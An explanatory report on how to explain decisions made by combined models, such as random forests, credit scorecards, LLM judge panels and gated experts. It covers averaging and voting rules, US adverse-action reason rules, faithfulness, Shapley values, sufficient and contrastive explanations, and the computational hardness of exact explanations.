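# What Counts as a Genuine Explanation of a Combined Model's Decision

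## What a combined model is and what explaining its decision means

A combined model produces one result by applying a combination rule, such as an average, a vote or a learned weighting, to the outputs of several components. The components may be small statistical models, scores, human experts or large language models. Lenders use combined models to score loan applicants, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers. Most recipients see only the result, which is awkward to explain because it comes from several components and a rule.

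A random forest is one example of a combined model. It is a collection of decision trees, each of which reaches a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Every tree learns from a different subset of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, and the forest averages their predictions or takes a vote. A small tree fits on a page, but *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) counts random forests among the models that are too complex to visualise.

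Credit scores have fewer and more meaningful parts. FICO (2026), the company whose scores most American lenders use, sorts the data in a credit report into five categories and gives each an approximate share. Payment history counts for about 35% of the score and the amounts a person owes for 30%. The age of the person's accounts counts for 15%, while recently opened credit and the variety of credit types count for 10% each. The actual calculation is proprietary. Chen and colleagues built an open model with a similar structure, which computes ten sub-scores from 23 features of an applicant and combines them into one probability of default. They used data from about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit.

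A third kind of system fuses different types of data. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had the language model GPT-5.1 judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. They queried it three times per listing: once with photographs, once with written data such as mileage and registration year, and once with everything. The answer to the combined query served as the overall advice, so no formula connects the two partial verdicts to the overall one. The researchers note that large pretrained models contain no ready-made photograph verdict, so anyone who wants one has to ask for it separately.

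A panel of language models is another kind of combined model. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) used three smaller models from different developers, instead of a single large one, to grade other models' answers. The practice has spread. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models to grade diagnostic output because it needed more than 10,000 gradings, far more than human experts could supply.

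### How several outputs become one

Write $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$ for the outputs of $M$ components on a case $x$. The simplest rule is the average:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x)$$

The hospital jury used averaging, and so did Verga and colleagues for grades from 1 to 5, where three judges often produce no clear majority. An average can be a number that no component gave. For example, grades of 5, 5 and 2 average to 4.

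Suppose 4 is also the correct grade, $y$. The squared errors of the three judges are 1, 1 and 4, which is 2 on average, while the combined grade has no error at all. The difference comes from an identity that Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, take from earlier work on ensembles:

$$(F-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-F)^2$$

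When a combined model averages its components' predictions, its error equals the components' average error minus the spread of their predictions around the combined prediction. The gain in accuracy therefore comes entirely from disagreement among the components, which the combined prediction does not show.

Averages also have a well-known weakness, which is that one judge's error can move the result without limit. If one judge out of $N$ is off by some amount, the average moves by that amount divided by $N$. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, describe an ordinary way this can happen. A judge returns malformed text, the software records zeros, and 4, 4 and 0 average 2.7. On one benchmark, such failures reached 33% for the smallest of their 13 judges on multilingual prompts, though the mean across the panel was 3.4%. They propose using the geometric median, the point with the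 smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For single grades, this is the ordinary median, which is 4 in this example.

When components return a yes or a no, the usual rule is a weighted vote with a threshold. Let $v_m(x)$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let the weights $w_m$ add up to 1. The decision is yes if

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m v_m(x) \ge \tau$$

and no otherwise. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of language models as sources of political information, has three judges with equal weights and a threshold of two thirds, so any two of them settle a question. Unequal weights can change the character of a vote completely. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and a threshold of one half, the heaviest component settles every case and the other two are there for show.

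Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, describes several voting rules for language models: approval voting, ranking, distributing points among the answers, and weighting votes by each model's stated confidence. He also tests protocols without a vote, in which models discuss until they agree or a designated judge model picks the answer. The components revise their answers during a discussion, so it isn't obvious which answers count as "the component outputs".

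In stacking, a second model learns how much weight each component deserves. The credit model of Chen and colleagues has this form. Each of the ten sub-scores $r_k(x)$ is a small model's own estimate of the probability of default, from between one and four related features. After training these separately, the researchers fitted

$$r(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k\, r_k(x)\Big), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

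where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and past loans determine $b$ and the weights $\alpha_k$. Because no weight can be negative, a worse sub-score can never improve the final result.

Stacking fixes its weights once training ends. Gating lets them vary with the input:

$$F(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m(x)\, f_m(x), \qquad a_m(x) \ge 0,\quad \sum_m a_m(x) = 1$$

A separate network, the router, computes the weights $a_m(x)$ for each case. Veselý and Jitaru found that learned routing beat fixed equal weights on all four of their tasks. For classification, they replace the sum with a weighted geometric mean, which raises each component's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them across components, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

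The rule for combining outputs can matter as much as the outputs themselves. Suppose three components put the probability of default at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.02, and a lender refuses anyone at 0.5 or above. A majority vote refuses the loan, and so does the plain average, at 0.54. The normalized geometric mean with equal weights is 0.41, which grants the loan, as does a router that puts 80% of the weight on the dissenting component, at 0.18. The three outputs are the same in every case, so listing them without the rule doesn't determine the decision.

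### One decision and the whole model

FICO's five percentages describe the score in general. They don't explain any one applicant's score, and FICO warns that the importance of any factor depends on the whole credit report. FICO delivers each applicant's score with a separate list of "score factors", ordered by their effect on it. In its 2018 public challenge, FICO asked researchers for both an explanation of the global model and local explanations of given predictions, according to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018).

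In the stacked credit model, the weight $\alpha_k$ is the same for every applicant, while its product with the sub-score, $\alpha_k r_k(x)$, varies by applicant. For a demonstration case with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, the largest products were 1.973 for past delinquency and 1.947 for the age of the applicant's accounts. Chen and colleagues then name the features that contributed most to those two sub-scores, such as an average account age of 48 months or less.

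They also offer a kind of statement that falls between the two levels. For a refused applicant, their software might report that the model also predicted default for all 594 past applicants whose accounts averaged less than 48 months. This is true, but the model's calculation adds up ten sub-scores and doesn't use the 48-month rule, so the researchers prefer to call such statements summaries. A reader would be wrong to take one as the cause of the refusal.

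### Disclosure, justification and explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things. The first is disclosure, which shows the model's component outputs, its weights, and perhaps the entire calculation. The second is justification, which gives grounds for accepting the decision. The third is explanation in the narrower sense, an account of why the model made this decision and not another.

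A good justification for a decision does not always explain how the decision was made. A lender can defend refusing a loan by pointing to missed payments, and the defence may be good even if the score depended on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, observe that whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade people, while the person who receives it wants to understand how the decision came about.

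They also take from social science the idea that "why P?" nearly always means "why P, rather than Q?" Answers to such questions are called contrastive explanations. In their example, "he was thirsty" explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Similarly, why a bank refused a loan rather than granting it is a different question from why it refused rather than offering half the sum. To answer either question from a complete list of the sub-scores, somebody must still work out what would have had to differ for the bank to make the other decision.

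The used-car study varied disclosure and explanation separately. Participants saw the overall advice alone, with the two partial verdicts, with an explanatory text, or with both. The researchers limited the text for the photograph verdict to visible condition and the text for the written-data verdict to technical specifications. Such a text gives reasons for a verdict, so this report calls it a justification. It may or may not also describe how GPT-5.1 reached the verdict. The gap between the reasons given and the decision is clearer in the hospital jury, where each judge gave reasons for its own score, but nobody gave reasons for the final score, which was the mean of the three.

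### Faithful, plausible and decorative

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. Either can occur without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in the training ties them to the model they are supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons given for it.

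They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Under a strict standard, a single counterexample rules out any method, and counterexamples are easy to find. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Asking by region seems more useful for combined models. For example, "the components agreed" may describe a unanimous vote well but a narrow majority poorly.

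The terms "faithful" and "plausible" don't quite capture what makes an explanation genuine, because a display can be accurate in every detail and still explain nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning* paper illustrates this with text classifiers that have two components. A selector picks out some words, and a predictor receives only those words and makes the decision. By the usual standard, the highlighted words are a faithful explanation because they were the predictor's only input. But suppose a film review mentions Iran and says the writer was disappointed by the length. If the selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews, it may pass on "disappointed" because that word reliably produces a negative verdict. The display would then accurately show the word the predictor received, but not that the selector chose it because the review mentioned Iran.

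A selector could even encode its verdict in the position of the highlights, which would make the highlighted words "functionally useless", in Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. For one selector design, it recovered the model's verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance, though on another dataset it did no better than guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the signal, as they acknowledge, but it does mean that nothing in the design rules that out.

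A display is decorative if it looks like an explanation but gives no correct information about why the decision came out as it did. Unlike an unfaithful explanation, it need not contain a false statement. In one car listing, the verdict from the photograph is "reasonable", the verdict from the written data is "overpriced", and the overall advice is "overpriced". GPT-5.1 did produce all three outputs, but the display doesn't show why the overall advice agrees with the written data rather than the photograph.

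### Where the views part

One view is that showing what each component contributed explains the combined decision. A rival view is that an explanation must state something true of the combined decision itself, such as which features guarantee it (a sufficient reason) or how much of the result each feature or component accounts for (a Shapley value). The third view is that an explanation should be judged by what it lets its reader do, such as contest a refusal, find a fault or decide whether to follow the advice.

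They disagree first about whether the outputs explain anything without the combination rule, since the same outputs can lead to a refusal or a loan, and about what an explanation can show when the rule is buried inside a language model. They also disagree about whether a component's output is a reason for the decision or just something else the system produced. They disagree most sharply about whether an explanation has to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is right, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works. This leaves open whether the system has explained anything to them.

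## The view that showing the components explains the decision

An additive scorecard is the best case for the view that showing the components is enough. It gives an applicant points for each of several facts, adds up the points, and compares the total with a cut-off:

$$S(x) = \sum_{k} s_k(x_k), \qquad \text{approve if } S(x) \ge c$$

Here $s_k$ is a table that turns one fact, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account, into points, and $c$ is the cut-off. Suppose a lender with a cut-off of 200 scores an applicant on four facts. In this made-up example, the lender also knows how other applicants scored on each:

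| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 35 | 55 | 65 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 180 | 205 | 240 |

The lender refuses the applicant solely because her total of 180 points is below the cut-off. Anyone who has her four numbers and the cut-off can redo the sum, find any mistake in it, and work out what would have changed the result. Each table scores one fact independently of the others, so the list of points leaves out no interactions, and 20 more points on any factor would have got her the loan.

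The stacked credit model of Chen and colleagues has nearly the same property. The function that turns its weighted sum into a probability increases with the sum, so the default risk is above 50% exactly when the sum is above zero. The ten weighted sub-scores and the constant therefore fully account for the last step of the calculation.

A list of points doesn't show the applicant why an account of a certain age earns 25 points rather than 40. Someone who holds this view can fairly reply that the answer lies in how the lender built the scorecard, and that the list does show how the scorecard produced this decision.

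### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

American lenders don't have to hand over such a table, but Regulation B requires them to give reasons. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The regulation's text, which a user quotes in the BankersOnline thread *reg b adverse action*, requires specific principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

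The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, explains how to choose these reasons in its official commentary. *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems, and both rely on the score being a sum of separate parts. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose totals were at or slightly above the cut-off. In the example, she falls furthest short on credit limits in use (20 points) and then on payment history (15). The other compares her points with the average for all applicants. Her largest shortfall is still on credit limits in use (30 points), but the age of her oldest account (25) comes second, ahead of payment history (20).

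For the same refusal, a lender that gives two reasons would therefore name payment history under one method and account age under the other. The CFPB accepts either method, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. This is a bit awkward for the view, because the choice of comparison group isn't part of the scorecard but affects which components count as the reasons. The obvious defence is to show the whole table, so that the lender doesn't have to select components. The commentary tends to discourage this, on the ground that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

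The law is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must relate to factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The notice need not include the points or the cut-off either, so an applicant could receive a lawful notice and still be unable to recalculate the score.

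Some lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgment. The commentary requires the reasons to come from the component that the applicant failed. If the lender refused the loan because of the score alone, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the application passed scoring but an officer refused it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. Some scores fall into a "gray band", where the score leads to neither approval nor refusal. If an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both components.

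The law doesn't treat every component output as a reason. If an officer refuses an applicant who has a good credit score, the score was part of the process but doesn't explain the refusal. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used in a refusal, along with the key factors that lowered it, much like the "score factors" that FICO supplies. The CFPB similarly says that disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for refusing the loan, because they explain the score and not what the lender did with it.

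*Compliance question of the month* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score, stable employment and consistent income because it could not determine whether the income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since the current income was sufficient, and against "immigration status", since that was not the actual reason. It suggests wording about the continuation or stability of income. A list of the applicant's score, job and income would have appeared to support approval.

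The commentary contains no exception for complex models. The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 about refusals based on complex algorithms but withdrew it on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. More recent amendments to Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, deal with disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*. These topics do not include the statement of reasons.

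### Explaining an ensemble through the members that fit the case

Unlike a scorecard's components, a neural network's calculations are not readable from the start. Wall, Cunningham and Walsh (2002), in *Explaining Predictions from a Neural Network Ensemble One at a Time*, tried to extend the approach to a group of networks that vote. They assumed that the networks specialise in different kinds of case, so that some are irrelevant to any given patient. They wrote that "explaining an ensemble involves explaining the ensemble members that best fit the example".

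The alternative at the time was to fit one readable model, a surrogate, to the behaviour of the whole ensemble. Wall and colleagues point out that a surrogate which closely imitates an ensemble tends to be complex too, and therefore hard to read. A later journal article, *Explaining the output of ensembles in medical decision support* (2003), makes the same argument for medicine and proposes explaining each case separately.

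The main test concerned whether a hospital should keep children with bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, overnight. The data covered 132 children and 22 features. Each network was trained on a different random sample, and their outputs were combined by majority vote.

To make a network readable, the researchers slightly altered the training cases, recorded the network's answers to them, and trained a decision tree to reproduce those answers. They then converted the tree into if-then rules. One rule is to send home any child with no dehydration, no retractions (skin drawing in around the ribs during breathing), an oxygen saturation above about 92.4%, and a low value on one further measurement.

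For a new child, the method applies every network's rules, counts the resulting votes, and throws out all the rules that didn't support the winning answer. It ranks the rest by how typical the child is of the training cases that each rule had classified correctly:

$$\text{fit} = \max_j \left| \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} \right|$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ among those training cases. A lower number means a better fit, and the whole rule fits only as well as its worst-fitting condition. Conditions without numbers, such as "no dehydration", count as a perfect fit. When a condition has only one limit, a value on the safe side of the mean also counts as a perfect fit.

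Many rules tied for a perfect fit. A doctor suggested that one worrying symptom may be enough to keep a child in hospital, whereas a child can be sent home only if they have none. The researchers therefore broke ties by choosing the simplest rule for admissions and the most detailed rule for discharges.

The doctor rated 60 rules for ten children excluded from the training data. He judged 90% of the rules correct and six excellent. For comparison, he rated 17 rules from a single tree that imitated the ensemble's vote. Two were excellent, and three had wrong or misleading conditions. Wall and colleagues concluded that the members' rules give more insight than rules for the ensemble as a whole.

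That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The share of excellent rules was about the same, 10% for the members and 12% for the single tree. The share with errors was 10% for the members and 18% for the single tree, a difference of a few rules. The doctor was Paul Walsh, who supplied the data and was one of the paper's three authors, although according to the introduction the comments would come from an independent expert.

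Walsh compared the rules with medical knowledge, so his ratings show whether they were good grounds for keeping a child or sending one home, but not whether the networks used those grounds. The paper's closest measure of faithfulness is how often a network and its own rules gave the same answer, which was 84% of the time on average. The networks are combined by majority vote without using the fit score, so a badly fitting network counts as much as the one whose rule the doctor reads.

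### Keeping every language model's answer

Language models already answer in words, so their outputs might seem to need no translation. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "consortium" of models that answer the same prompt without seeing each other's work. The system keeps every answer, and another language model, the reasoning agent, compares them and writes the final one. In this design, explainability "emerges naturally from observable differences between models and preserved intermediate outputs".

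Proponents of this view claim three benefits for showing the components. It reveals where the models agree and disagree, and so exposes uncertainty that a single answer would hide. It also lets people compare the models' interpretations and reasoning. The third benefit is that the system can withstand one model's hallucination or overconfidence, which would make the result more reliable but wouldn't explain it.

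The paper doesn't test whether any of this makes decisions easier to explain. It describes five applications, from podcast scripts to psychiatric diagnosis, with prompts and sample outputs, but reports no measure of explainability. Nobody tried to use the preserved answers, unlike participants in experiments that reveal component outputs.

Still, some evidence in the samples favours the view. In one sample, three models graded gum inflammation tooth by tooth from a photograph. For one upper tooth, two models gave level 2 and the third gave level 1, which matched the reference observation. Only one model reported anything for the lower jaw, so the reasoning agent called those findings less reliable and suggested a second assessment. In fact, that model had found all six of the inflamed lower teeth in the reference observation and graded four of them correctly, though it also listed an upper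 tooth by mistake. A dentist who saw only a majority verdict could have missed the inflammation in the lower jaw.

The psychiatric example is less encouraging. Each model was instructed to give only the name and code of a disorder, and not to express uncertainty unless no diagnosis applied, so there were no lines of reasoning to compare. For a patient with flashbacks after an accident, two models answered post-traumatic stress disorder and the third answered "Unknown". The reasoning agent could only guess that the third model might be more cautious.

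In the radio-signal example, the preserved answers show that the reasoning agent made a mistake. Two models, Pixtral and Qwen, gave the label "SSVT unknow", and a third gave "unknown". In its text, the agent describes Qwen's answer as "SSVT", treats Qwen as confident, and leans towards SSVT, citing a majority. Keeping the original answers lets readers catch this mistake, but those answers alone do not explain why the final answer leaned towards SSVT. If the agent's text describes how it reached its conclusion, the reason was a misreading that appears in none of the three component outputs.

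### Gated experts

The components of a gated model are usually called experts. If the experts are simple formulas and the router gives one of them nearly all the weight in a case, a reader can look at that formula and ignore the rest. Raffa Ugolini, Tanelli and Breschi (2025) claim in *CoCoAFusE* that blending a few simple experts makes a model flexible "while retaining a substantial degree of local interpretability".

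How much it retains depends on how the model combines the experts, and the paper distinguishes two ways, mixing and blending. Each expert predicts a range of outcomes, with a mean and a spread. Under mixing, every outcome comes from one expert, which the model selects with a probability equal to its weight. Under blending, the model averages the experts' means and variances to form one distribution. CoCoAFusE can move between the two depending on the input.

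In one of the paper's examples, the first expert has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the second has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Mixing produces two peaks, near −2 and 3, and a reader can trace each peak to an expert. Blending produces a single peak at

$$0.4 \times (-2) + 0.6 \times 3 = 1$$

Both experts assign very little probability to outcomes near 1. If either expert had a weight close to 1, the blend would nearly match that expert's prediction, and that expert's formula would fairly explain the result. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a reader needs both formulas, the weights and the blending rule, and may still wonder why the router assigned those weights.

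### Conditions for the view

Showing the components can explain a combined decision if the components are readable, the combination rule is public, and the combination is simple enough to follow. A component is readable when people can tell what its output means and where it came from. The 35 points for credit limits in use meet that standard because they come from a table about one fact. A diagnosis code from a language model is easy to read, but it doesn't show where it came from. Even a clear label may misdescribe what an expert does.

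Disclosing the rule is easy for a lender with a cut-off and much harder for a system with a reasoning agent. Bandara and colleagues print the agent's instructions, which include a preference for answers that several models support. But instructions to a language model differ from the procedure that turns the answers into a result, as the misread radio label shows. Numerical weights are easy to publish, but they can mislead readers about how much influence each component has.

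A combined model may be too much to follow even when its rule is public and its components are readable. Suppose a forest of 500 small trees refuses a loan by 300 votes to 200. Each tree fits on a page and the rule is a plain majority, so the lender could disclose everything and a patient applicant could check the count. She would still have to work out what in her application led 300 different trees to vote against her, which she could not learn from any single tree.

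## The view that an explanation must hold of the combined decision

On the rival view, the applicant whom 300 of 500 trees voted to refuse needs a statement about the forest's decision, such as "with an income this low, the forest would refuse you whatever else was in your application", rather than reasons taken from individual trees. The same statement could also be true of a forest with 50 trees, or of a single tree.

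On this view, a combined model is a function from applications to decisions. If two lenders use completely different components but would make the same decision on every application, the same explanations hold for both.

### Three kinds of explanation

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, give formal definitions of the main candidates. Write $F(x)$ for the decision on a case $x$ with $n$ features. For a set $S$ of features, $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is the case that takes its values from $x$ for the features in $S$ and from another case $z$ for all the others. A sufficient reason is a set $S$ that guarantees the decision:

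$$F(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

All $n$ features together trivially meet this definition, so people look for small sets. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its features would break the guarantee. A minimal reason need not be the smallest, since a different set with fewer features might also be sufficient.

A contrastive explanation is a set $S$ whose change can reverse the decision:

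$$F(x_{\bar S}; z_S) \neq F(x) \quad \text{for some } z$$

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a three-feature example that, recast in terms of loans, shows the difference between a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation. A lender approves anyone who has an adequate income and pays on time, and also anyone who has a guarantor. It refuses an applicant with an adequate income, late payments and no guarantor. Her late payments and lack of a guarantor together form a sufficient reason, because anyone with both would be refused at any income. Either of them alone is a contrastive explanation, because changing it would have got her the loan.

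Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision without changing any feature in the sufficient reason, but those features are enough to guarantee the decision.

A Shapley value is a number for each feature $i$. With $N$ for the set of all features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big), \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big]$$

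If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, $v(S)$ is the approval rate among applicants who match $x$ on the features in $S$. Someone reading an application one feature at a time could revise the estimated chance of approval after each feature. A feature's Shapley value is the average revision it causes over all possible reading orders. The values add up to this applicant's decision minus the overall approval rate.

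### Income, payments and a majority vote

Suppose a lender combines three models. Models A and B each approve an applicant if her income is adequate, model C approves her if her payments are on time, and the majority decides. A and B always agree, so they always form a majority, and the decision depends on income alone.

All three models vote to refuse an applicant with an inadequate income and late payments. Her income is a sufficient reason for the refusal, since A and B would refuse her whatever her payment record. Her late payments are not a sufficient reason, because she would get the loan despite them if her income were adequate. Income is also the only minimal contrastive explanation.

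To compute the Shapley values, suppose half of all applicants have an adequate income, half pay on time, and the two are independent. The lender then approves half of all applicants. Learning that this applicant's income is inadequate lowers her chance of approval from one half to zero, whether or not we already know about her payments. Learning about her payments never changes her chance of approval. The Shapley values are therefore −1/2 for income and 0 for payments.

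Someone who explains each component separately and then averages the explanations gets a different answer:

| | Income | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1/2 | 0 |
| Model B | −1/2 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average of the three models | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Majority decision | −1/2 | 0 |

The average assigns one third of the refusal to her payments, when the correct share is zero. The error is easy to miss because the last two rows both add up to −1/2. It could also lead the applicant to waste effort. If she caught up on her payments and applied again, she would win C's vote but still be refused by two votes to one.

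Averaging the components' Shapley values does give the right answer when the lender averages the components' scores. In that case $F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m$, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts such expected values with fixed weights, so

$$\phi_i(F) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_i(f_m)$$

This property is called linearity. If the lender set interest rates according to the share of models in favour, late payments would account for a third of the result. A vote also compares that share with a threshold. Catching up on payments would raise the share from zero to one third, but this is still below the threshold, so the decision would not change. With any averaged score that has a cut-off, the averaged Shapley values are exact for the score but can be wrong about the decision.

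Sufficient reasons don't combine simply either. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proposes a shortcut called a majoritary reason, a set of features that guarantees the individual votes of more than half of the trees. Income is a majoritary reason in the example because it guarantees the votes of both A and B. A majoritary reason also guarantees the combined decision, and a simple algorithm finds one quickly.

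But the shortcut can include irrelevant features. Suppose that B instead approves only homeowners and C approves only tenants. Their votes always cancel out, so income still decides every case, but it now settles only A's vote. A majoritary reason would therefore have to include home ownership, even though it makes no difference to the decision. Checking each component separately cannot reveal that home ownership is irrelevant, because the cancellation depends on B and C together.

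The zero for payments in the table depends on income and payments being independent, an assumption Bassan and colleagues also make about features in their analysis. If instead 80% of applicants with an adequate income pay on time, compared with 20% of the rest, late payments are evidence of a low income. Learning that an applicant pays late then lowers the estimated chance of approval from 50% to 20%. The same formula now gives −0.35 for income and −0.15 for payments, so payments get 30% of the credit even though the decision does not depend on them.

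This seems like a serious problem for using Shapley values of this type to explain one person's refusal. When features are correlated, the values partly measure what a feature reveals about the decision, as well as what the decision depends on. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations avoid the problem because their definitions don't involve probabilities.

### How hard exact explanations are to compute

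An obvious objection is that nobody can compute such explanations for a realistic combined model. Bassan and colleagues examined how the difficulty of several questions changes when many models vote instead of one model deciding. Their results for decision trees and linear models are as follows, where "easy" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem:

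| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | easy | coNP-complete | easy | coNP-complete |
| How small can a contrastive explanation be? | easy | NP-complete | easy | NP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | easy | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| With these features fixed, what share of cases keep the decision? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
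| What is a feature's Shapley value? | easy | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Every known algorithm for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems takes exponentially long on some inputs, and most computer scientists believe no fast one exists. Researchers believe $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are harder still. The #P problems involve counting solutions, which also tends to be harder than finding one.

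For decision trees, every question gets harder once many trees vote, and stays hard even if each tree has a small constant size. Roughly speaking, each tiny tree can check one part of a long logical formula, and the vote combines the results. A single neural network is already as hard to explain as a group of them, because a group can quickly be rewritten as one larger network.

Linear models quickly become hard to explain when they are combined. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and votes to approve if the total reaches a threshold. For a single model, it's easy to check whether some fixed features guarantee a refusal. They do if the total stays below the threshold even when every other feature is set to the value that helps the applicant most.

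With two linear models, a value that helps the applicant with one may hurt her with the other. Bassan and colleagues prove that this makes the check hard by relating it to Subset-Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Suppose that each yes-or-no feature adds a certain number to an applicant's total. One model approves totals of at least 100, the other approves totals of at most 100, and the lender refuses the loan if the models disagree. Only an applicant with a total of exactly 100 gets a loan. To find out whether any change could reverse a refusal, the lender has to know whether any combination of features adds up to exactly 100. With 60 features, there are about $10^{18}$ combinations.

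Bassan and colleagues summarise this as a result about two linear models, but the number depends on the type of explanation. Computing Shapley values is already hard for one linear model, while their proof of full $\Sigma_2^P$ hardness for finding the smallest sufficient reason uses five.

Subset-Sum is hard only if the numbers are very large or very precise. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can keep a table of all the totals possible so far and update it one feature at a time. Two ordinary lending scorecards with points in the tens or hundreds would therefore cause no difficulty. Bassan and colleagues also show that the problem remains hard for large groups of linear models even when the weights are small, at least for Shapley values and the counting question.

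A small number of trees stays manageable for a different reason. Each tree sorts an applicant into exactly one of its leaves, the end points where it gives an answer. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves. A program can go through each combination, check whether any applicant could land in all its leaves, and count the votes. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can easily check. Ten such trees have $10^{20}$, and this method is infeasible for a forest of 500. The smallest sufficient reason is again an exception because it is hard to find even for one tree, but finding a minimal one remains feasible.

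Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who care about explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. This advice is rather odd from a reader's point of view, because three trees with 1,000 leaves each would satisfy it and nobody could read them. In this line of work, "interpretable" means that a computer can produce an explanation efficiently, which Bassan and colleagues distinguish from the more usual question of whether people understand the model.

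### What solvers manage in practice

These results concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if some inputs take very long, but the models that people train may not be among those inputs.

Researchers have tested this with solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes how to translate a random forest into such conditions. Each path through a tree becomes a condition stating which answers lead to which vote, and further conditions represent the majority rule.

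To find a sufficient reason, one starts with all the applicant's features and tries to drop them one at a time. For each feature, the solver searches for a possible applicant who matches on the other features still kept but gets the opposite decision. If there is none, the feature can be dropped. One pass produces a minimal sufficient reason, so only one search per feature is needed, though any search could in principle take very long.

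Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions by boosted trees on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features, and every search finished within the five-minute limit. A boosted-tree model adds up its trees' scores instead of counting their votes, and these models had 50 small trees per class. On a laptop, finding a sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds. Finding a contrastive explanation took about half as long on average.

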